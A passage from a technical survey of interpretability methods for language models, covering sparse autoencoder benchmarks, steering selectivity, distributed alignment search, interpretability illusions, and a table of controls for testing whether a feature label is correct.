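As with DAS, a high score doesn't show that a latent labelled "country" is labelled correctly, because the mask selects latents by their effects and may leave that one out.

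*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports some of the most recent scores, for autoencoders trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The activations were whitened, meaning rescaled so that every direction varies equally. One configuration averaged 71.7%, with a Cause score of 69.8% and an Isolation score of 73.6%. These scores look better than the latents' scores in the *MIB* table, but the attributes and the autoencoders' training differ, so we can't infer progress from the comparison.

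In the same experiment, five training runs that differed only in their random seed gave standard deviations of 0.9 points for the average score and 2.1 points for Isolation. If two papers each report one autoencoder and their scores differ by a point, the difference may be due to chance.

*C²R* (2026) adds a training term that reduces two known faults of sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and absorption. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several latents. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for "European city" might not activate on Paris if there is a separate latent for Paris. Either fault could make a swap fail, since changing one latent would leave the others in place. The *C²R* autoencoder scored about the same on RAVEL as an ordinary one, which the paper counts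 as a success because the change did no harm. The result is also mild evidence that splitting and absorption are not what keeps the scores low, although a trained mask can partly make up for both by selecting several latents.

The RAVEL metric may be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench's metrics, including RAVEL. According to a summary in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), several of the metrics were noisy or failed to track how well an autoencoder had recovered known features, but the summary doesn't specify which ones.

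### Sentences with four known concepts

Country and continent are correlated in the world, and nobody can adjust that correlation. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, therefore generated their own text. A grammar with random choices produced 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four known concepts:

- Voice: active or passive.
- Tense: present or past.
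- Sentiment: positive, neutral or negative.
- Domain: news, science, fantasy or other.

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment and is about science. The researchers could choose how often any two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They left the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, unchanged and varied only the text they trained the autoencoders and probes on.

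For example, if two properties are each true of half the sentences, they agree in 75% of sentences at a correlation of 0.5 and in 95% at 0.9. In theory, a couple of sentences in which only one property is true are enough to distinguish them.

Mueller and colleagues first tested how well concepts could be read from the latents. For each concept value, they found the latent whose activation correlated best with it, then averaged these correlations. Probes, which are trained on the labels, scored highest by a wide margin. Their scores hardly changed up to a training correlation of 0.5. Above that, most methods got worse, including the probes. The exception was the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between texts. Its score held steady until the training correlation reached 1.

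A threshold of 0.5 is worrying for ordinary labels because many correlates are at least that strong. Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for a concept's correlates before trusting that a feature represents it. The exact threshold comes from a setup with four concepts and simple sentences, and could differ for natural text.

A finer analysis found that latents mostly responded to only one concept each, but that concepts were spread across multiple latents. When the researchers trained probes on a limited number of latents, accuracy kept improving noticeably until they allowed at least ten. By the usual correlational measures, then, the latents were well disentangled, so one might expect changing a "science" latent to leave sentiment and tense alone.

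### Steering one concept and moving several

To check this, Mueller and colleagues steered the model with one latent at a time. They set the latent to five times its maximum on the training text, decoded the result and added back the autoencoder's error. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the evidence for every concept had changed.

Steering with a latent usually strengthened its own concept, but it also shifted many of the others. The researchers summarise this in a selectivity score:

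selectivity = |change in the latent's own concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|

Both changes are in log-probability, and the sum leaves out other values of the same concept because raising science should lower fantasy. The average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of model, autoencoder and training correlation. At 0.3, the unwanted changes add up to more than three times the intended one. A latent for "science" can disturb seven unrelated values (two of voice, two of tense and three of sentiment), so each would move, on average, about half as much as science itself.

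A few latents did much better. In Gemma, the best top-k latent had a selectivity of 1.21, meaning its effect on its own concept was larger than all its side effects combined.

Surprisingly, the correlation in the training text hardly affected selectivity, which for the standard autoencoder was the same at a correlation of 0.1 as at 0.9. Confounded training data therefore can't be the main cause of the side effects. The probes are also an unlikely cause, since each was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others.

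The strength of the steering is a more plausible explanation for the side effects, because probes trained on ordinary states may give odd readings when a latent is set to five times its maximum. An interchange intervention might produce fewer side effects.

### Why separate directions can still interfere

Mueller and colleagues then steered with two latents at once. The combined effect was nearly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). They call such latents disjoint, meaning that each acts on its own part of the state and neither alters what the other does. Although these latents don't interact, they still disturb each other's concepts.

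A small example makes this clearer. Suppose a state has two numbers, x and y. A "science" latent changes only x, and a "positive" latent changes only y, so their directions don't overlap at all. The later layers, however, read both concepts from both numbers:

science = 1.0x + 0.2y

positive = 0.6x + 1.0y

| Change | Science | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the "science" latent by 2 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
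| Raise the "positive" latent by 2 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Raise both by 2 | +2.4 | +3.2 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the latents are disjoint. But neither gives independent control, because raising "science" also makes the text more positive. Independent control would require the later layers to compute sentiment without using x, and comparing the two latents' directions can't reveal whether they do. The same goes for interchange interventions, which also change the state along a latent's direction.

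Disjointness is still useful because the effects add up, so a researcher can calculate a combination that moves only one concept. In the example, raising the "science" latent by 2 and lowering the "positive" latent by 1.2 leaves sentiment unchanged and raises science by 1.76. Judged by effects, this combination deserves the label "science", rather than the latent that activates on scientific text.

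### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

The latent that correlates best with a concept may also be the wrong one to change. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Arad and colleagues, who found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are distinct from those that control it in the output.

This makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, because the state at each token has to represent the text so far and also prepare what comes next. One latent might activate whenever the text is in French, while another makes the model more likely to write a French word. Someone who reads top-activating examples could label both "French". The first would pass tests of whether its activation tracks French text but might fail every test that swaps its value between inputs, and the second could do the opposite.

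For this reason, Mueller and colleagues chose latents for steering by their estimated effects rather than by correlation. They used a gradient estimate, like the one Marks and colleagues used for agreement, to find the latent whose removal would most weaken a last-layer probe's evidence for the concept. Steering with these latents still affected several concepts.

A label should therefore make clear whether it describes the inputs that activate a feature or the feature's effect on the output. "Active on French text" and "makes the model write French" are different claims, and each needs its own counterfactual input pairs.

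### Changing the subject or a distractor

An experiment by Delisle and Tan shows that the method used to pick latents can completely determine the result. Language models often have a few enormous activation values, which concentrate up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct this direction from many different sets of latents, and the random seed determines which set it learns. Removing any one of these latents badly damages the model, so they rank highest in importance. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained with a different seed.

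Delisle and Tan tried two remedies. One keeps the autoencoder but excludes from the ranking any latents that point partly along the dominant direction. The other removes that direction before training and adds it back afterwards. To test whether this gives more useful latents, they used subject–verb agreement with pairs of the kind described earlier, building 32,000 prompts from ten templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words.

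For example, the prompt "The key near the cabinet" should be followed by "is". A donor prompt makes the subject plural ("The keys near the cabinet"), so the next word should be "are". A control prompt makes only the distractor plural ("The key near the cabinets"), so the next word should still be "is". All versions have the same number of tokens, and the test prompts use templates and words that were not used to choose the latents.

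Delisle and Tan chose the five latents from each top 50 that shifted the model most towards the donor's verb on separate prompts. Then they swapped in the values of these five. A test succeeds only if the donor's values change the preferred verb and the control's values don't. The table shows the percentage of tests that succeeded, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Ordinary ranking | Dominant latents dropped | Direction removed before training |
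|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the same autoencoder's score rose from 0% to 32% when the researcher ignored a small group of latents. Someone using the ordinary ranking would have concluded that the autoencoder had no latent for the subject's number. In Gemma, where the dominant direction is weaker, the ranking already contained suitable latents and the remedies made no difference.

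Almost all the failures were swaps that had too little effect. The control swap left the verb unchanged in at least 98% of prompts for every model, but this is weak evidence on its own, because latents that had no effect also passed the control every time. The control result is most informative for Gemma, where the same latents changed the verb in nearly two-thirds of the donor swaps.

Changing one latent worked almost as well as changing five, with success rates of 64.5% instead of 64.8% in Gemma and 8.7% instead of 9.0% in GPT-2. Doubling the size of the change raised success to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 79% in Gemma, while halving it brought success close to zero in every model. These latents clearly affect the choice of verb, but at their natural values they often can't outweigh whatever else in the state indicates the original grammatical number.

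Some of that other information probably sits in the reconstruction error, the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Delisle and Tan left this error in place in the first experiment. In a second, they applied the edits to the reconstruction without the error, and the success rate without the dominant latents rose to 34% in GPT-2, 67% in Pythia-1.4B and 77% in Gemma. The second experiment also chose latents and test prompts differently, so removing the error may not explain the whole increase.

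Agreement was the easier task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the second experiment reached 12% in GPT-2 and at most 3.3% in the other models. These results are far from those Makelov and colleagues got with autoencoders trained only on such sentences.

The distractor rules out the rival label "some noun is plural", but not "the next word is *are*", because the subject and the verb always change together in these prompts. A latent that only promotes "are" would pass every test in the table. To check for this, a researcher could apply the same swap to a prompt that ends before a reflexive pronoun, such as "The robot near the door repaired". The swap should make "themselves" more likely than "itself" if the latent represents the subject's number, but not if it only promotes "are".

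## Swaps that succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the label

A swap that produces the predicted answer supports a label only if the network normally uses the swapped feature to reach such answers. The altered state might instead produce that answer through a computation that never happens on real inputs. A swap can also fail when the label is right, for example because the network stores a second copy of the variable elsewhere.

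### A working direction made of two useless ones

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network with three hidden numbers to show how a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. The network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, because h₃ carries x to it. The number h₁ also equals x, but its weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. The number h₂ has a weight of 2 but is zero on every input, so it is dormant.

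With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The table shows the results of swapping different directions.

| Direction | Value in the base run | Value in the source run | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 5 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 3.54 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

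Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but swapping along the direction halfway between them works as well as swapping h₃. The value along this direction differs between the base and source runs because h₁ differs. The swap adds half of that difference to h₂, which has a weight of 2, so the output changes by the full difference. If a researcher labelled this direction "the input", the label would pass both a reading test and a swap test. Testing more pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the swap gives the predicted output for every base and source.

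Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to pick the other name. The layer 8 neurons are between these two groups of heads and seemed to play no significant part. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a DAS direction on these 3,072 neurons. The neurons affect later layers only through a matrix that reduces their activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from those layers.

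The table shows the percentage by which each swap lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect of the swap.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in these neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
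| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping only the direction in the neurons removed almost half of the model's preference, although swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the direction's effect vanished when its disconnected part was left out. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect without its disconnected part, but "disconnected" is defined more loosely there, as the part that the three main name-picking heads can't use to direct their attention.

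Overfitting can't explain the result for the neurons, because the test sentences had new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend running searches like DAS on the residual stream, where every earlier component has to write its information about that position.

### Is it an illusion?

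Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that h₃, the direction that really carries the signal in the small network, also fails the test. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

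That figure depends on whether the researcher rescales the shortened vector to length 1, as the swap formula requires. With rescaling, the swap has its full effect again, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because only one direction, (0, 2, 1), affects this network's output, and both shortened candidates point along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice the share that h₃ keeps. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in the network used to illustrate the problem, though it may work better in a layer with 768 outputs.

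Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's behaviour barely changes. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that a model often spreads a signal over several components, so three components with an effect of this size would together flip the answer.

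Makelov and colleagues also tested facts, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in. They found directions that changed the model's answer but lost their effect without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just make the model give the source's answer, and would probably not work for any other fact.

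Makelov and colleagues concede that the neurons could contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out. Swapping one subspace would then reveal a real feature, even though swapping all the neurons would do nothing. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect doesn't depend on trained weights. They also expect such directions in every layer of neurons between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part.

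The two groups agree on the calculations but disagree about whether we learn anything about the network from a direction that could carry a variable but normally doesn't. Wu and colleagues would treat well-established cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Whether such a direction supports a label depends on what the label is for. The claim that later layers use a feature is about ordinary runs, so a direction that works through a dormant pathway doesn't support it. Someone who only wants to change the model's answers may not care whether the pathway is normally active.

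### When a part has more effect than the whole

Swapping along a single DAS direction often has more effect than patching the whole state, even though it copies only part of the source's state. In the preprint *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether this excess comes from the network or from how the direction was trained.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state. To first order, meaning that we treat the later layers as linear over the distance of the swap, the effects are

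whole state: w·Δ

one direction d of length 1: (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the state into orthogonal directions, their separate effects add up to w·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

For example, suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, so w = (1, 1), and the source differs from the base only in h₁, so Δ = (1, 0). Swapping along the direction halfway between w and Δ changes the output the most.

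| What the researcher swaps | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between w and Δ | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| Direction at right angles to it | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The halfway direction does better because it also raises h₂, which is the same in both inputs. This doesn't mean that it isolates the variable better. If θ is the angle between w and Δ and is less than 90°, the largest possible effect of one direction is

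½(1 + 1/cos θ) × (effect of the whole state)

In the network with three hidden numbers, θ is about 72°, so swapping along some direction has 2.1 times the effect of swapping the whole state. That swap would change the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the source's output is 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's state at the final token, where patching the whole state gives exactly the source's output. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows an effect up to about 3.3 times that of whole-state patching. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Each model's median effect was between 1.6 and 3.0 times the whole-state effect.

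They then changed only the loss, training from the same starting directions to match the effect of changing the whole input. The resulting directions typically had an effect within 3% of that target. Cross-entropy has no such target. If the source run gives "French" a probability of 85%, a swap that reaches 85% still has a positive loss, so training keeps pushing the probability towards 100%.

A correlate that lowers the effect of the whole state could also produce an excess. For example, some pairs for subject–verb agreement change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that change only the number, but the excess was about as large. The excess also remained on new pairs when they were built the same way as the training pairs.

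### DAS's lead on CausalGym

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how far their swaps shift the log odds of the answer. DAS ranked first. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided DAS's published scores by those of whole-state patching and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size.

They also found that the benchmark's code mistakenly exchanges the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, whereas the other methods did so in only 76 of 600 cases. When they corrected the error and reran five model sizes, DAS stayed ahead on the 19 affected tasks too.

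CausalGym also measures selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. DAS typically beat whole-state patching on selectivity only in the two smallest of the nine models. Its lead in the main ranking is therefore poor evidence that it finds cleaner features than the other methods.

### A three-step check on one direction

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same place. One of their examples uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The source review has a negative adjective and verb, and the model has to complete a verdict on the film.

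A DAS direction at "cherished" in layer 10 shifts the log odds of the verdict by 86% of the full effect of changing the input. By itself, this looks like strong evidence that the model stores the sentiment there. The check has three steps:

1. Measure what copying the whole state at that word achieves, alone or in addition to copying one other part of the sentence, and take the larger effect. Here it is 10% of the full effect, with a 95% interval from 9.3% to 11.0%.
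2. Divide the learned effect by this value. The ratio is 8.5, with an interval from 7.8 to 9.3, so most of the learned effect is an excess that comes from the training objective.
3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses this place. Here it is above zero, so the network does carry some sentiment at this word.

Repeating the swap with later attention weights held at their values from the base run lowers the learned direction's effect from 86% to 9%. The direction therefore works mainly by making later tokens attend more to "cherished".

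DAS often had a much larger effect than whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS at 18,221 places in six small models, and its effect was significantly larger at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. These changes were usually small, with a median of 4% of the full effect.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so the misleading direction in the three-number network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. A ratio above 1 doesn't refute a label, since the direction may contain the labelled variable and also exaggerate its effect. For example, swapping the DAS direction in GPT-2's residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, lowered the logit difference more than swapping the whole state did (140.7% against 123.6%).

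### Why accuracy can hide the excess

Interchange intervention accuracy measures only whether the predicted answer ranks first. If patching the whole state gives a logit difference of 4 and patching along a DAS direction gives 12, each counts as one success. When whole-state patching succeeds on every pair, no direction can score higher, even if it greatly exaggerates the effect.

At the last layer, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in the 1,103 cases above, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that it was significantly more accurate in only 555 of them. In 317, both methods were right on every test pair. Comparing the two methods' logit differences would show DAS's larger effect in these cases too.

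For a benchmark like RAVEL, the comparison makes sense only for the Cause score, since whole-state patching copies every attribute.

### Featurizers that can fit any network

DAS rotates the state before swapping part of it. A more flexible featurizer could also transform the state nonlinearly, which would help if the network stores a variable that way. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the featurizer, any causal model that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

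The main assumptions are that every input gives a different state in each layer, and that every output can be reached from some state in each layer. A sufficiently complicated featurizer can then identify the input from the state, compute the value of any variable and store that value in a separate coordinate. After the swap, it can produce a state that makes the network give the predicted output. The featurizer then does all the computation that the label attributes to the network.

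Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such featurizers. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the sentences about Mary and John. With a flexible reversible network as the featurizer, they reached almost 100% IIA on held-out sentences, even in models with random weights. They also matched the causal model, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

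Linear featurizers approached a perfect score only in fully trained models. Restricting the featurizer therefore makes the test more informative, but it assumes that the network stores variables linearly. There is no principled way to choose how flexible the featurizer should be. Comparing featurizers of different sizes helps, since simpler ones became sufficient in these experiments as the model trained. A high score on a trained model is much better evidence when it comes from a simple featurizer that fails on random weights than when it comes from one that also succeeds on them.

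The theorem shows what is possible, but training on limited data may not find it. On the task with four objects, one causal model stayed near 50% even with the flexible featurizer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the featurizer's limited size. A researcher therefore can't know in advance whether a nonlinear featurizer will fit every causal model. The nonlinear versions of DAS that improved the scores for cities need the same test on random weights.

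### States that no input produces

Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), show that many common interventions create states unlike those the network reaches on real inputs. They distinguish harmless divergence, which doesn't affect the claim under test, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways.

The three-number network has examples of both harmless and pernicious divergence. On real inputs, h₁ and h₃ are always equal and h₂ is zero. Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the mismatch is harmless because h₁ has no effect on the output. Swapping the misleading direction gives (3, 2, 1). The output changes because h₂ is nonzero, so this divergence is pernicious.

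To find the problem, the researcher has to compare the altered state with real ones along the directions that later layers use. Checking the state's length wouldn't reveal it, because the altered state (3, 2, 1) has a length of 3.7, which is between the lengths of the base state (1.4) and the source state (7.1).

Grant and colleagues propose an extra training loss that keeps altered states close to natural ones. It reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they have tried it only in a few simple settings. They also suggest testing interventions on larger datasets. Harmless and pernicious divergence remain difficult to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

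### Features fixed in advance and trained subspaces

Training a subspace to produce the predicted answers favors any subspace that produces them, including one that works through dormant pathways. A feature fixed in advance, such as an SAE latent, wasn't selected for producing those answers. If swapping it at its natural value gives the predicted answer, the result is less likely to come from a chance combination of disconnected and dormant parts.

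An SAE latent could still have this problem in principle, because it reads from one direction and writes to another. In the three-number network, for example, a latent might read h₁ and write to h₂. Training the SAE to reconstruct the state discourages this, because h₂ is always zero and writing to it would increase the reconstruction error.

Trying thousands of latents and keeping those with the largest effects can bring the risk back, because the search selects for large effects much as training does. Directions computed from a fixed formula can also carry the risk. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured directions given by the average difference between two classes of input, and the summed effect of these directions was 0.88 times that of whole-state patching. But the direction halfway between this difference and the gradient had 2.11 times the effect of whole-state patching, even though it wasn't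 trained.

### Failed swaps that don't refute a label

Swaps often fail because the same information is available elsewhere. The film review has two sentiment words, "sweet" and "cherished", and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying the layer 2 state at either word moved the verdict only about half as far as copying the whole layer. Swapping a correctly labelled "positive sentiment" feature at "sweet" could therefore leave the most likely verdict unchanged, because "cherished" still indicates a positive one. Swapping the feature at both words would show whether this is the reason.

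A variable can also be spread over several units. Wu and colleagues looked for the position of the repeated name in the outputs of single attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each head scored 0% IIA on its own. Together, the two heads that earlier research had identified as responsible scored less than 20%, while all the heads combined scored about 48%. Testing only one head at a time would have suggested that none of them carries the position.

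Mueller and colleagues found concepts spread over ten or more SAE latents, so swapping a single latent can fail even if its label is correct. The researcher can instead swap a group of latents and compare the result with swaps of random groups of the same size.

A swap could also fail because the researcher made it one layer too early or at the wrong word, even if the network uses exactly the variable in the label. In the same experiment, a direction at the last token scored about 70% after layer 8 but 11% just before it. Wu and colleagues also tried 16 earlier tokens together, one layer earlier, and got 3%.

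Later layers may compensate for a swap. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found components that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher removes another component. Such components could also restore the original answer after a swap. To check, the researcher can hold the suspected backups at their values from the base run and repeat the swap. If the swap now has a larger effect, the backups were counteracting it. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake, because it would also block the feature's normal route to the output.

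A failed swap counts more strongly against a label if patching the whole state at the same place does change the answer. That place then holds the information needed to change the answer, but this feature doesn't carry it, or doesn't carry enough of it. If whole-state patching fails too, the researcher should first look for a better place. Whole-state patching might also fail because two parts of the state cancel each other out, a possibility Makelov and colleagues considered for the neurons in GPT-2.

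### Controls for each problem

| Possible problem | Control | Result that favours the label |
|---|---|---|
| The swap uses a dormant pathway | Remove the part of the direction that later layers can't use, and swap the rest | The effect stays about the same |
| Training exaggerates the effect | Copy the whole state at the same place and compare logit differences | The feature's effect is no larger |
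| The featurizer does the computation | Train the same featurizer on a copy of the network with random weights | The score falls to chance |
| The swap creates an unnatural state | Compare it with real states along the directions that later layers use | The states are similar |
| The researcher selected the feature by its effect | Test it on new words and templates, at a strength fixed in advance | The effect persists |
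| Another copy preserves the old answer | Swap the feature at both places | The answer changes only after the joint swap |
| Several units share the variable | Swap them together, and compare random groups of the same size | Only the chosen group changes the answer |
| The position or layer is wrong | Map the effect of whole-state patching across positions and layers | The feature works where the whole state does |
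| Later layers compensate | Hold suspected backup components at their base values | The effect grows |

Whole-state patching should usually come first, because it needs no training and shows whether the chosen location matters. Removing the disconnected part is easiest for neurons, because their output matrix shows exactly which directions have no effect. In the residual stream, later components together may use every direction, so the researcher must first know which components matter for the task.

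None of these controls replaces control pairs, because a feature that tracks a correlate could pass every one of them.
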